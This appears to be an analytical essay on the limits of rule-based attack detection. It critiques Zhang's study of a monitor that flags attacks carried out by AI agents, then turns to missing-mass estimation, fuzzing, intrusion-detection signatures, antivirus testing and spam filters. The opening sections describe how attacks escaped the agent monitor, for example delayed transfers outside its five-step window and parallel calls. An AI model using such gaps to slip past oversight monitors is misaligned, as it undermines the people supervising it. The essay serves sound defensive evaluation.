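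Zhang's breakdown of the attacks on gemini-2.5-flash suggests what went wrong. Of the 135 attacks, 54 fall into seven clusters of 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6, and Zhang describes the other 81 as singletons with no shared pattern. If each singleton is its own pattern, eight rules can cover the seven clusters and one singleton, or 55 attacks. $C_8$ is then 41% instead of 27%, and the entropy is about 5.9 bits.

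The reported entropy of 2.81 bits is $\log_2 7$, the entropy of seven equally common patterns. Zhang notes the match and takes it as a sign of a nearly uniform distribution. But this figure leaves out the 81 unclustered attacks, 60% of the total, so it seems to describe only the clusters. Eight rules would be enough to cover all seven patterns, which would put the ceiling for the clusters alone at 100%. The $C_8$ of 27% matches neither that ceiling nor the one for the full set of 135 attacks.

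Something similar may have happened with gpt-4o-mini. Zhang writes that one pattern covers 96% of attacks on models of this kind. If a second pattern covered the other 4%, the entropy would be 0.24 bits, which matches the reported figure. But with only two patterns, $C_8$ would be 100%, not 97%.

Another problem is that, according to the description of the method, Zhang extracted patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed. This hardly matters for gemini-2.5-flash, because the monitor missed 94% of attacks. For deepseek-chat it missed only a quarter, and we can infer little from those attacks about the patterns in the rest. Zhang takes the fact that no model's recall exceeds its $C_8$ as confirmation of the theorem. But if recall covers all attacks and $C_8$ only the missed ones, the theorem does not relate the two numbers.

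On that description, the low entropy of gpt-4o-mini could also mean that one more rule would have caught most of the missed attacks. The monitor missed 31% of attacks on this model, and if 96% of those followed one pattern, a rule for that pattern could have raised recall from 69% to almost 99%. Zhang may have had such a rule but been unable to use it. Two invariants raised too many false alarms, and Zhang estimates that switching them off reduced coverage by 20 to 28 percentage points.

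### Why recall differed between the models

The recall figures require only a count of the attacks that set off the monitor, so the errors in entropy and $C_8$ do not affect them or the gap between 75% and 6%.

Recomputing the correlation from the table confirms the value of −0.87. Without the two Gemini models it is −0.96, so they do not create the relationship. But the reported $C_8$ predicts recall just as well, with a correlation of 0.87, so the data give no reason to prefer entropy. The sample is also only eight models from five developers, and it is unclear what the published entropies measure.

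A low ceiling cannot explain most of the differences in recall. Between deepseek-chat and claude-haiku-4-5, the reported $C_8$ falls by 19 points, from 98% to 79%, while recall falls by 50 points, from 75% to 25%. Even if the ceilings are right, the monitor caught less than a third of what eight well-chosen rules could have caught on claude-haiku-4-5. Zhang attributes gaps like this partly to mismatch, since the rules came from attacks on gpt-4o-mini and other models carry out attacks differently. Mismatch may well be the main explanation for all eight models. Under this list, a model whose calls differ from those of gpt-4o-mini would have lower recall than one whose calls resemble them, even if its attacks were just as repetitive.

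Deriving a separate list for each model would help distinguish mismatch from variety. If variety is the problem, the new lists should do little better than the old one. Zhang ran this test only for Gemini and found no gain. This is weaker evidence for variety than it first appears, because the bound does not predict it. Recall was 6% and the reported ceiling was 27%, so new rules could catch up to another 21% of attacks without exceeding the bound. Zhang is right that retraining does not change the ceiling, but the old rules were far below it.

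Something else must have stopped the new rules from working, and two of the clusters suggest possible reasons. One consists of a balance check followed by a delayed transfer. A long enough delay puts the transfer outside the five-step window, and a rule for shorter delays would also flag ordinary payments. The other consists of calls issued in parallel, which may have no clear order for a sequence rule to test. The 5% limit on false positives could have removed other rules. Zhang does not report how many new invariants the retraining produced or how many passed that limit, so the result does not show which obstacle mattered.

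Nobody appears to have published a replication. The nearest independent evidence comes from Kekatos and colleagues, whose five broader rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful AgentDojo attacks across 22 models. Recall varied widely there too, but it was far above 6% for every model.

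## Rules derived from past attacks

The top-n share is the ceiling for someone who already knows which patterns are most common. Most rule writers have to learn that from the attacks they have collected, and this puts a second ceiling on their rules. If each rule matches one pattern, and its writer took that pattern from a collected attack, then no rule on the list can catch an attack whose pattern is absent from the collection. Statisticians call the total share of such attacks the **missing mass**. If U stands for the missing mass, recall on new attacks from the same distribution satisfies

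$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) \le 1 - U$$

however many rules the list holds. The patterns in the collection account for 1 − U of all attacks, and the rules match nothing else.

In the example of 100 attacks, 29 rules catch all 100. How many of the next 100 attacks those rules would catch depends on U, which nobody can observe directly.

### Estimating the missing mass

Take one attack out of the collection and check whether its pattern appears among the other 99. For any attack of pattern A, B, C or D, it does. For each of the 25 one-off attacks, it does not. An attack picked at random is therefore new to the rest of the collection 25% of the time, and the next attack from the same source should be new about as often. With $f_1$ for the number of patterns seen exactly once, the estimate is

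$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire) traces it to Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book, and operators tended to pick the same entries. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry was one he had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

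A pattern with share p is absent from N independent attacks with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the average missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$, so it adds $p(1-p)^{N-1}$ to the average of the estimate, $f_1/N$. The two terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare patterns. Summing over all patterns shows that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/N, or one percentage point for 100 attacks.

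The 29 rules should therefore catch about 75% of new attacks, but the rules for patterns seen only once contribute almost none of that. McAllester and Schapire's general formula estimates the combined share of these patterns as $2f_2/(N-1)$, where $f_2$ is the number of patterns seen exactly twice. The example has no such patterns, so the estimate is zero. This rough estimate suggests that the four rules for repeated patterns would catch about as many attacks as all 29.

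Of the 135 missed attacks on gemini-2.5-flash, Zhang left 81 unclustered. If each of those 81 is its own pattern, the missing mass is about 81/135, or 60%, and single-pattern rules written from these attacks could catch only about 40% of new attacks of the same kind. Seven rules, one for each cluster, would catch nearly all of that 40%.

The estimated missing mass, like the top-n share, depends on how the analyst sorts the attacks. For the malicious files in the example, it is 96% when they are sorted by hash, 25% by family and 0% by goal.

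### A limit on rules and a limit on data

Adding rules raises only the first ceiling, $C_n$, while observing more attacks raises only the second. The table compares the two ceilings for a million patterns with shares proportional to 1/rank.

| Number | Ceiling for that many rules, if the writer knows every pattern | Average ceiling for any number of rules written from that many attacks |
|---|---|---|
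| 100 | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 69% |

To reach the same ceiling, this defender needs about ten times as many observed attacks as rules.

Zhang's conclusion that more data would not help against Gemini's attacks therefore holds only for the first ceiling. For a list of eight rules, both ceilings are about 40% in the 135 attacks, so an operator would need both more attacks and more rules to go much higher.

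Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) make a similar distinction for machine-learning models in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They split a model's accuracy into two parts, its accuracy on situations with enough training examples and its accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how often those situations occur. A better model may improve the first part, but if the second part dominates, the problem is a lack of data. Single-pattern rules have zero accuracy on patterns their writer never saw, so the formula gives the second ceiling for them.

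### How far off the estimate can be

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate between 0.608/N and 0.617/N, where N is the sample size. The square root of the upper bound gives a typical error of at most about 11 percentage points for 50 attacks, 8 for 100 and 7 for 135.

Guarantees for a single sample are much weaker. With 100 attacks, McAllester and Schapire's 95% upper bound on the missing mass is 92 percentage points above the estimate. In the running example, the bound is 117%, so it rules out nothing. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 8,500 attacks.

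Small estimates need particular care. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is consistent for every distribution when accuracy is judged by the ratio of the estimate to the true value. If no pattern in a collection appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though some patterns may still be missing.

These estimates assume that attacks are independent draws from a source that does not change. If the 40 attacks of pattern A came from one person running the same script 40 times, they are closer to one draw than to forty. Counting them as one makes 26 of 61 attacks one-offs and raises the estimate from 25% to 43%. The source can change too, if attackers change their methods. Zhang's attacks come from a fixed test suite, so the 60% figure applies to further attacks of the sort that suite produces, and criminals may behave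 quite differently.

### The pre-deployment test

Zhang's pre-deployment test begins with 50 attacks on the new model. The operator clusters them and calculates the entropy of the clusters. If the entropy is above 2 bits, Zhang expects recall below 20%, and the operator rejects the monitor. If it is below 0.5 bits, Zhang expects recall above 50%, and the operator deploys the monitor. In between, the operator has to judge the risk. Zhang set both thresholds using results from the same eight models, so they have no independent support.

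Theorem 3 is meant to show how many attacks the test needs. If the operator sees $\hat{m}$ clusters in N attacks, it claims that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat{H} - H| \le \log_2(\hat{m})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the plug-in estimate, which uses each cluster's share of the sample in place of its true share. Zhang calculates that keeping the error within 0.3 bits at 95% confidence takes 51 attacks if there are three clusters and 226 if there are ten. So even by this formula, 50 attacks are too few for a model with scattered attacks. For the 88 patterns in the Gemini sample, the formula would give about 855 attacks.

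The theorem, which should hold in 95% of samples, is false, however. Suppose attacks are distributed like the passwords in the earlier example, which has an entropy of 0.28 bits: 99% follow one pattern and the other 1% are spread over about a million ($2^{20}$). In about 60% of samples, all 50 attacks follow the common pattern, so the operator sees one cluster. Because $\log_2 1 = 0$, the theorem then puts the error at exactly zero. But the estimate is 0 bits, so the true error is 0.28 bits, and the theorem fails in all of these samples.

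The proof treats $\hat{H}$ as an average with one term for each attack, $\log_2(1/\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the sample share of that attack's cluster. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms strays from its expected value. But the terms are not independent, because moving one attack to a different cluster changes $\hat{p}$ for every attack in both clusters. They can also exceed the maximum of $\log_2 \hat{m}$ that the proof assumes. With three clusters, that maximum is about 1.6 bits, but an attack alone in its cluster in a sample of 50 contributes 5.6 bits.

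McDiarmid's theorem, which McAllester and Schapire use for the missing mass, covers quantities that depend on the whole sample, as long as changing one attack has a limited effect. Applied to $\hat{H}$ with 50 attacks, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the estimate lies within about 1.4 bits of its own average. That margin is almost as large as the 1.5-bit gap between Zhang's two thresholds.

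That average is also lower than the true entropy, although the proof equates the two. A sample tends to look more concentrated than its source, partly because the patterns it misses add nothing to its entropy. A sample of one attack has an entropy of zero, and a sample of 50 cannot exceed 5.6 bits, even if its source has a million equally common patterns and an entropy of 19.9 bits. This bias makes the test more likely to approve a monitor.

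The test can give the wrong answer even when the entropy estimate is accurate. Suppose 90% of attacks follow one pattern and the other 10% are spread evenly over $2^{20}$ patterns. A typical sample of 50 has 45 attacks of the common pattern and 5 that each follow a different pattern. Its entropy is 0.70 bits, which is between the thresholds, but the true entropy is 2.47 bits. An operator with enough data to estimate the true entropy would reject the monitor, although one rule could catch 90% of attacks.

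### Testing on held-out attacks

The operator can answer their question much more directly from the same 50 attacks. One rule catches 45 of them and the other 5 are one-offs, so the estimated missing mass, the probability that the next attack is of a type not yet seen, is 5/50, or 10%.

Measuring recall on the attacks that supplied the rules can greatly overstate how many new attacks the rules will catch. If a million patterns are equally common, a sample of 50 attacks almost certainly contains 50 different patterns. Eight rules, each matching one pattern, then catch 16% of the sample but only 0.0008% of new attacks.

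A better test splits the attacks at random. The operator writes rules from one half, starting with the most common pattern, and counts how many attacks in the other half the first rule catches, then the first two, the first three and so on. This gives a curve of recall against the number of rules, which the operator can report with the missing mass estimated from the first half. The curve levels off at about 1 − U. If it is still rising at the longest list the operator can run, more rules would help. If it has flattened well below 100%, more single-pattern rules from the same attacks won't help, and the operator needs more attack data or a different kind of rule.

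Small samples also limit this test. With 50 held-out attacks and a recall near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. But the operator can see that uncertainty, and the curve measures recall directly.

### Fuzzing and the testing of AI models

Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a forest, where each input is an animal and its path through the program's code is its species. The missing mass is then the chance that the next input takes a new path.

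Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash. The first crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

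Many patterns can remain unseen even when the missing mass, the chance that the next draw shows a new pattern, is tiny. Böhme estimated that after 12 hours the fuzzer AFL had found only 78% of the paths it could reach. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) treats the missing mass and the total number of species as the two extremes of one problem, with the first concerning a single further draw and the second an endless search. The total is often harder to estimate. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 reachable paths, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408.

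AFL also breaks the assumption of independent draws, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would execute 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It executed 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to this adaptive sampling. Böhme still found that the estimates became more accurate as the runs went on. But they apply only to inputs that AFL can generate, so an attacker using another method may find paths that the estimates leave out.

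Red-teamers, who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, seem to have made little use of the estimate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six metrics, including the rate at which the system finds distinct vulnerabilities and how many of six threat categories it reaches. None of them estimates the share of attacks still unseen. Counting the patterns that appeared only once would not be enough to estimate that share, because a search designed to find new attacks does not produce each pattern as often as real attackers would.

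The closest recent work concerns ordinary failures of AI agents. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address the problem that testers who repeatedly check their estimate of this probability, and stop once it looks low enough, may stop on a lucky low value. Their method calculates an upper bound that holds at every point in the testing at once, with a chosen confidence, so testers can stop at any time.

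In an experiment with 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents, a language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories. They drew sessions at random and needed 3,045 on average before the bound on the missing mass fell below 10%. The missing mass is the share of all sessions, successful or not, that would contain a new kind of failure. About 15% of sessions contained a failure, so if the missing mass were 10%, about two in three failures would still be of a new kind. Single-pattern rules for the known kinds could then catch only about a third of future failures.

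Li and colleagues can also correct for test tasks that differ from real ones, but only if the tester knows how much more or less often each task occurs in the tests than in real use. A developer who chooses the test tasks may know this for ordinary users, but for attackers the developer would need to know how often they will try each kind of attack.

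## Intrusion detection and antivirus signatures

A short list of rules can catch more real attacks when attackers repeat themselves more often. Security companies can measure this repetition because their products report what they detect on millions of computers. The result again depends on how analysts sort the attacks. Most attacks fall into a handful of patterns when sorted by the software flaw they exploit, but attacks hardly repeat at all when sorted by file.

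### Attacks sorted by vulnerability

In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi (2015) counted the attacks on each vulnerability (a specific flaw that an attacker can exploit). The data came from the security company Symantec, whose products recorded 75.7 million network attacks on 374 vulnerabilities between July 2009 and December 2012. For each group of software, the table shows what share of the attacks targeted the most attacked vulnerabilities.

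| Software | Vulnerabilities | Attacks (millions) | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Office and email programs | 146 | 3.16 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Browsers | 55 | 0.55 | 68.2% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Plugins, such as Flash Player | 86 | 24.75 | 24% | 31% | 46.9% |

Four or five flaws, 5% of the Windows vulnerabilities, accounted for 57% of all the attacks in the study. If each signature covers one vulnerability, the ceiling for five signatures is therefore at least 57%. The top fifth of all four groups, about 75 vulnerabilities, accounted for 82% of the attacks.

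Plugins were the exception. Allodi suggests that users seldom update software that runs in the background, so old flaws in it stay useful to attackers for years. In Java, which was grouped with the plugins, flaws disclosed in 2010 or later showed the same steep decline as those in other software, but older flaws did not.

Allodi attributes the concentration to attackers' dislike of extra work. Someone who already has an exploit that works on enough machines gains little by buying or writing another. In the data for Apple's QuickTime, a second exploit became common only after the first had declined sharply. Among the Internet Explorer flaws disclosed in 2010, one exploit at a time led the others by at least a factor of ten. So a single well-chosen signature could potentially catch a very large share of these attacks in any one month, but the operator would have to keep changing the signature.

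All these percentages are shares of the attacks that Symantec's products detected, so attacks that matched no signature are missing from the data. If the products missed one attack for every one they recorded, and none of the missed attacks used the leading Windows flaws, the 57% would fall by half. The data also come mostly from consumers' computers, which Allodi considers unlikely to face targeted attacks.

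### Attacks sorted by file

*Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, uses data from the antivirus company Trend Micro. In seven months of 2014, about 1.14 million computers reported 3.07 million downloads of 1.79 million different files, an average of 1.7 reported downloads per file. Of these files, 99.75% were each downloaded by fewer than 20 of the monitored computers.

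The researchers checked each file against lists of known software and the results of more than 50 antivirus programs, once around the time of the download and again almost two years later. They labeled 9.9% of the files as malicious, 2.3% as harmless, and 4.8% as likely to be one or the other. The remaining 83% were still unknown. More than 69% of the computers had downloaded at least one unknown file, so files that are individually very rare still reached most users.

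The study is good evidence that rare files are extremely numerous, but it cannot show what share of malicious downloads the common ones account for. Under Trend Micro's reporting rule, once 20 computers had reported a file, the others stopped reporting it, so no file could appear in the data more than 20 times. About 177,000 of the files were malicious. Because of the limit, a blocklist of 1,000 hashes could catch at most 20,000 of at least 177,000 reported malicious downloads, or 11%. About 4,500 files reached the limit, and the data cannot show whether each went on to 21 computers or 100,000. The share of all malicious downloads that the most common hashes would catch depends on those files.

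The 83% also doesn't measure undetected malware, because an unknown file may be harmless. Most rare files probably are, like the one-machine files in the study by Li, Roundy and colleagues.

Attackers can produce rare files automatically. In *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) studied tools that disguise shellcode, the machine instructions that an attacker injects into a running program, by making each copy look different while doing the same thing. Part of the code is filler, and the attacker can choose among 55 interchangeable instructions for each byte of it, so N bytes of filler have $55^N$ versions. Ten bytes already give about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. If all versions were equally likely, a million rules that each matched one exact version would catch about one copy in 250 billion.

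The paper concludes that modelling such code with signatures, or with certain statistical methods, is "likely an intractable problem". As with Cohen's self-altering virus, the number of versions supports this conclusion only for rules that match exact copies. Song and colleagues therefore concentrate on the short stretch of code that must stay executable and is the hardest to disguise. Their conclusion is also about what the tools can generate, but the distribution of attacks depends on which tools attackers use and how often.

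### Rules in use at a security company

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) examines about 130,000 network rules at a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks. The company bought most of the rules from two suppliers, Emerging Threats and the team that maintains Snort's official rules, and wrote the rest itself. Its analysts group suspicious alerts into incidents, investigate each one and grade its severity. The alert and incident logs run from mid-2009 to mid-2018.

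| Event | Number | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 62,321,663 | 19,744 |
| Incidents | 150,437 | 6,720 |
| Incidents that posed a risk to the client | 13,589 | 2,618 |
| Successful break-ins | 106 | 80 |

About 0.5% of the rules, 672 in all, raised 80% of the alerts. This resembles Allodi's steep curve, but an alert is often not an attack. The analysts considered only 1.2% of alerts worth investigating, and only 89 of the 672 busiest rules ever contributed to an incident. An operator who kept only those 672 rules would lose nearly 99% of the rules that had led to an investigation.

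The paper's abstract attributes more than 80% of both alerts and incidents to 0.5% of the rules. The body contradicts this for incidents, associating 80% of them with 4,806 of the 6,720 rules involved and describing the distribution as very uniform. The break-ins were also scattered, with 80 rules involved in 106 cases. One break-in can set off several rules, so this doesn't mean there were 80 separate patterns, but it suggests that the most serious attacks were not repeats of a few common ones.

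Alert counts overstate how often separate attackers repeat one another, because repeated alerts from one event are closer to one observation than to many. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the 672 busiest rules and found that 28% of the 50 were quiet until a single event set them off, in some cases thousands of times in a day.

About 85% of the rules never raised an alert. Some of them had no chance to, because the rule records run until 2021 but the logs stop in 2018. But the records also omit commercial rules that the suppliers deleted before the company began keeping copies, and some of those may never have raised an alert either. The rule writers saw little reason to delete a rule that wasn't raising alerts. One said an attacker might still use the old version of a tool, so it was better to leave the rule active.

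Individual rules seldom change. Depending on the collection, between 65% and 97% of them remained in use without any meaningful update. But the lists keep growing. *Security* (2018), which studied Snort signatures from the end of 2007 to September 2016, also found that maintainers added many more than they removed. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that n stays fixed over several years.

If every supplier wrote rules for the most common patterns first, their lists should overlap a lot. Vermeer and colleagues compared the parts of the rules that specify what to match. Of about 115,000 distinct versions, only 63 appeared in more than one of the three organisations' collections. The true overlap in coverage is probably larger, because the comparison counts two differently worded tests for the same attack as different. Still, the company's own rules made up only 3% of the total but were involved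 in 27% of the incidents that analysts judged genuine. The purchased lists were apparently far from the best possible lists for these clients.

None of this gives the company's recall. Attacks that set off no rule left no entry in the logs, so nobody knows how many there were.

### Attacks newer than the rules

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set to test how often old rules catch new attacks. Of the attacks, 183 were newer than the rules and 173 were older. *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (2022) dates the rules to 14 November 2006.

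Snort detected 17% of the newer attacks on average, whereas it would have detected none if each rule caught only one exploit. Holm made a more conservative estimate of 8.2% by considering how easily the relevant rules raise false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them.

The likely reason is that the rules test for something that old and new exploits share. For example, a rule that flags web requests for a sensitive system file will flag any exploit that requests the file, including one written later. Other rules describe a vulnerability instead of a particular exploit for it. Esler (2013), who worked at Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, wrote on the Snort mailing list that the company's rule writers "quite often" examined a vulnerability and found that an existing rule covered it. Sometimes they then only added a reference to the old rule.

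If each exploit counts as a pattern, Holm's result shows that some Snort signatures match several patterns, so the bound does not apply to them as Zhang claims it does. An analyst could instead count the feature that several exploits share, such as a request for a sensitive file, as the pattern. Each rule may then match only one pattern, in which case the bound holds. But many new exploits then fall into old patterns, so the missing mass is smaller than the share of exploits that are new.

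Snort detected 54% of the older attacks on average, although the rule writers could have known about all of them. It may have missed the rest because the set had no rule for them or because a rule failed to match.

Holm's test counts each attack once, however often criminals use it. The two detection rates would give an overall recall of about 35% if half of real attacks were newer than the rules, and about 52% if only 5% were, or possibly more if rule writers had covered the most popular exploits first.

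*Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2025 survey, still describes signature-based systems as among the most widely deployed in network security. It also lists an inability to detect unknown attacks among their limitations, which is too strong given Holm's result. Allodi's data end in 2012 and the alert logs of Vermeer and colleagues end in 2018, so the shares among today's attacks may be quite different.

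### Counting computers instead of files

Tests of antivirus products usually give every malicious file the same weight. A product that misses one file in ten scores 90%, whether each missed file reached a million computers or only one. In *Does Prevalence Matter?*, Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues (2015) rescored 17 products from a test by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, using weights based on Microsoft's records of how many different computers had encountered each file and each malware family.

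Weighting each file by how often it was encountered works poorly, because a very common family may consist of files that each appear once. Weighting by family alone is also unreliable, because a tester may have too few samples of an important family. Jenxcus was one of the most common families in March 2015, but Microsoft had seen only 12 new program files from it before the test, because it spread mainly through scripts. As a compromise, Stewart and colleagues divided the families into four bands by prevalence and weighted each band by its share of real encounters. Within a band, a miss counted for more if the file and its family were common.

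| Scoring | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Every file counts equally | 86.26% | 99.96% |
| Weighted by prevalence | 98.83% | 99.99% |

The product in last place under equal weights missed 13.74% of the files. It missed at most 1.17% when files were weighted by prevalence, so most of what it missed must have been rare. Weighting by prevalence moved five products by three or more places, and the product that came last had been fourteenth under equal weights. Products that dropped sharply had missed more files from common families such as Gamarue and Jenxcus than their close competitors.

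Using the same test, a competitor could thus advertise that the last-placed product misses almost 14% of malware, while the product's maker could claim that it misses about 1%. A vendor's figure for malware that escapes signatures means little unless the vendor states whether it counts files or computers, how it chose the samples and how long after their first appearance it tested them. Testing a day later can lower the figure if the vendor releases a signature in the meantime.

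The prevalence weights are also biased, because Microsoft can count encounters only with malware that somebody has identified. A family that no product recognises gets no weight, however many computers it has infected. Stewart and colleagues warn that relying on one vendor's records can skew the results.

### Weighting by damage

Prevalence is still a poor guide to harm when a rare attack does most of the damage. *Threat prevalence* (Loeven, 2012), an opinion piece by a security company employee, argues that the economics of antivirus leave the victims of such attacks until last. Vendors at the time received 100,000 or more new malicious files a day, mostly minor variations of known malware, but Loeven estimates that they could produce only between a couple of dozen and several hundred new signatures a day. They therefore put the threats to most of their customers first. A company targeted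 by custom malware may have to make its own blocklist of hashes.

The counting bound extends easily to damage. Let $w_i$ be the average damage from an attack of pattern i. The share of all damage that comes from attacks the rules flag then satisfies

$$R_w(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } p_i w_i}{\sum_i p_i w_i}$$

The proof is the same as before, with $p_i w_i$ in place of $p_i$. The best list now covers the patterns for which share times damage is highest. Treating $R_w$ as the share of damage prevented also assumes that flagging an attack stops it in time.

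Suppose the 100 attacks in the running example cause $500,000 of damage, and one of the one-off attacks, a targeted theft, accounts for $316,000 of it.

| Pattern | Attacks | Damage per attack (thousand dollars) | Total damage (thousand dollars) | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted theft | 1 | 316 | 316 | 63.2% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 100 | 20% |
| A | 40 | 1 | 40 | 8% |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2% |
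| D | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2% |
| 24 other one-offs, together | 24 | 1 | 24 | 4.8% |

Rules for A, B and C catch 70 attacks, the most that three rules can catch, but those attacks cause only 30% of the damage. Replacing the rule for C with one for the theft reduces the number of attacks caught to 61 but raises their share of the damage to 91.2%.

The most valuable rule on the second list, the one for the theft, is also the one the list's writer is least likely to have. Rules for the other 28 patterns would together cover only 36.8% of the damage, so if nobody has seen the theft before, no list of single-pattern rules taken from past attacks can cover more than that.

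Weighting the Good-Turing estimate in the same way means using the damage from one-off attacks instead of their number. The one-offs caused 68% of the damage, so rules written from this collection should catch attacks that cause only about 32% of future damage, compared with 75% of future attacks by number. The damage estimate depends almost entirely on the theft. Without it, the one-offs would account for 13% of the damage, and the same calculation would suggest coverage of 87%.

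## Spam filters and blocklists of addresses and sites

Spam rules can test the text of a message or the address it came from. The bound fits address rules closely, because a blocklist entry usually lists a single address. It is not very informative for text rules, since one word can appear in messages from thousands of unrelated senders.

### From one word to fifteen

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that Graham wrote for a web-based mail program. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. He had collected about 4,000 spams and about 4,000 ordinary messages, so these rates amount to nearly 3,200 spams caught and about 48 ordinary messages wrongly flagged.

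The bound does not apply to this rule if each advertiser counts as a pattern, because the rule then matches many patterns. If each telltale word counts as a pattern, the shares overlap, because a spam email usually contains several such words. A second word that appeared in 30% of spam would bring the sum of the two shares to 109.7%, so the bound would not limit how much spam two rules could catch.

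Graham spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. He found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognise, and stricter filters flagged more ordinary mail. He reckons that for most users, losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. If that means ten times worse, a new rule that catches another 1% of the spam, or 40 messages, is worth adding only if it flags fewer than 4 of the 4,000 ordinary messages. The rule for "click" flagged 48 ordinary messages, which was acceptable only because it caught 3,200 spams.

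He then switched to word statistics. In an interview with USENIX, Graham said that he did not invent this approach, known as Bayesian spam filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His program counts how often each word occurs in the two collections and converts the counts into a probability $p$ that a message containing the word is spam. It doubles the counts from ordinary mail, to make false positives rarer, and keeps every $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

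$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter treats the message as spam if $P$ exceeds 0.9. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence would score 0.9997. Words with low probabilities reduce $P$. One spam contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each at 0.99, but also "shortest" and "mandatory", each below 0.05. Its fifteen words gave a $P$ of 0.9027, just above the threshold.

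Graham reports that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. But he does not describe a separate set of test messages, and the figures come from one person's mail. Even if the filter flagged none of 4,000 ordinary messages as spam, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. One spam got through because it contained "perl", "python" and other words common in Graham's correspondence. He expected that a filter trained on a non-programmer's mail would have caught it.

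### Adding up weak tests

SpamAssassin combines evidence more simply, by adding up the scores of the tests that match, so no single test has to be reliable. Suppose a filter has 20 tests worth one point each, and each test matches 40% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail, independently of the others. The table shows how much spam and ordinary mail the filter would flag at different thresholds.

| Points needed to flag a message | Spam caught | Ordinary mail flagged |
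|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 0.26% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 0.003% |

With a threshold of one point, each test is a rule in the strict sense, and the list is useless because it flags most ordinary mail. Raising the threshold to five turns the same tests into a good filter. Real tests do worse than the calculation predicts because they are not independent. A newsletter that contains "click" probably also contains "unsubscribe", so harmless messages collect several points more often than they would if the tests were independent.

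The ceiling for 20 rules does not apply to this filter. The developer would need 15,504 strict rules, one for every set of five tests, to get the same behaviour.

Graham objects that nobody knows what a score means, not even the developer, who has to decide how many points the word "sex" deserves. His own filter also adds scores, as the logarithm of his formula makes clear:

$$\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i \log_{10}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

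A word with a probability of 0.99 adds about 2.0 points, one with a probability of 0.05 subtracts about 1.3, and the threshold of 0.9 corresponds to 0.95 points. The advantage of his method is that it sets the scores, including the negative ones, from counts in real mail.

### Lists of addresses

A blocklist of single addresses meets most of the theorem's premises almost by definition, because each connection comes from one address and each entry matches only one address.

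Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 lists of suspect internet addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Companies and volunteers distribute such lists as "threat intelligence". To measure what share of attackers a list covers, the researchers needed an independent count of attackers. They could get one for scanners, which are computers that probe the internet for weak points. The University of California, San Diego runs a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million addresses that are mostly unused and so receive little legitimate traffic. The researchers counted a computer as a likely scanner if it contacted 25 of those addresses on the same port within five minutes.

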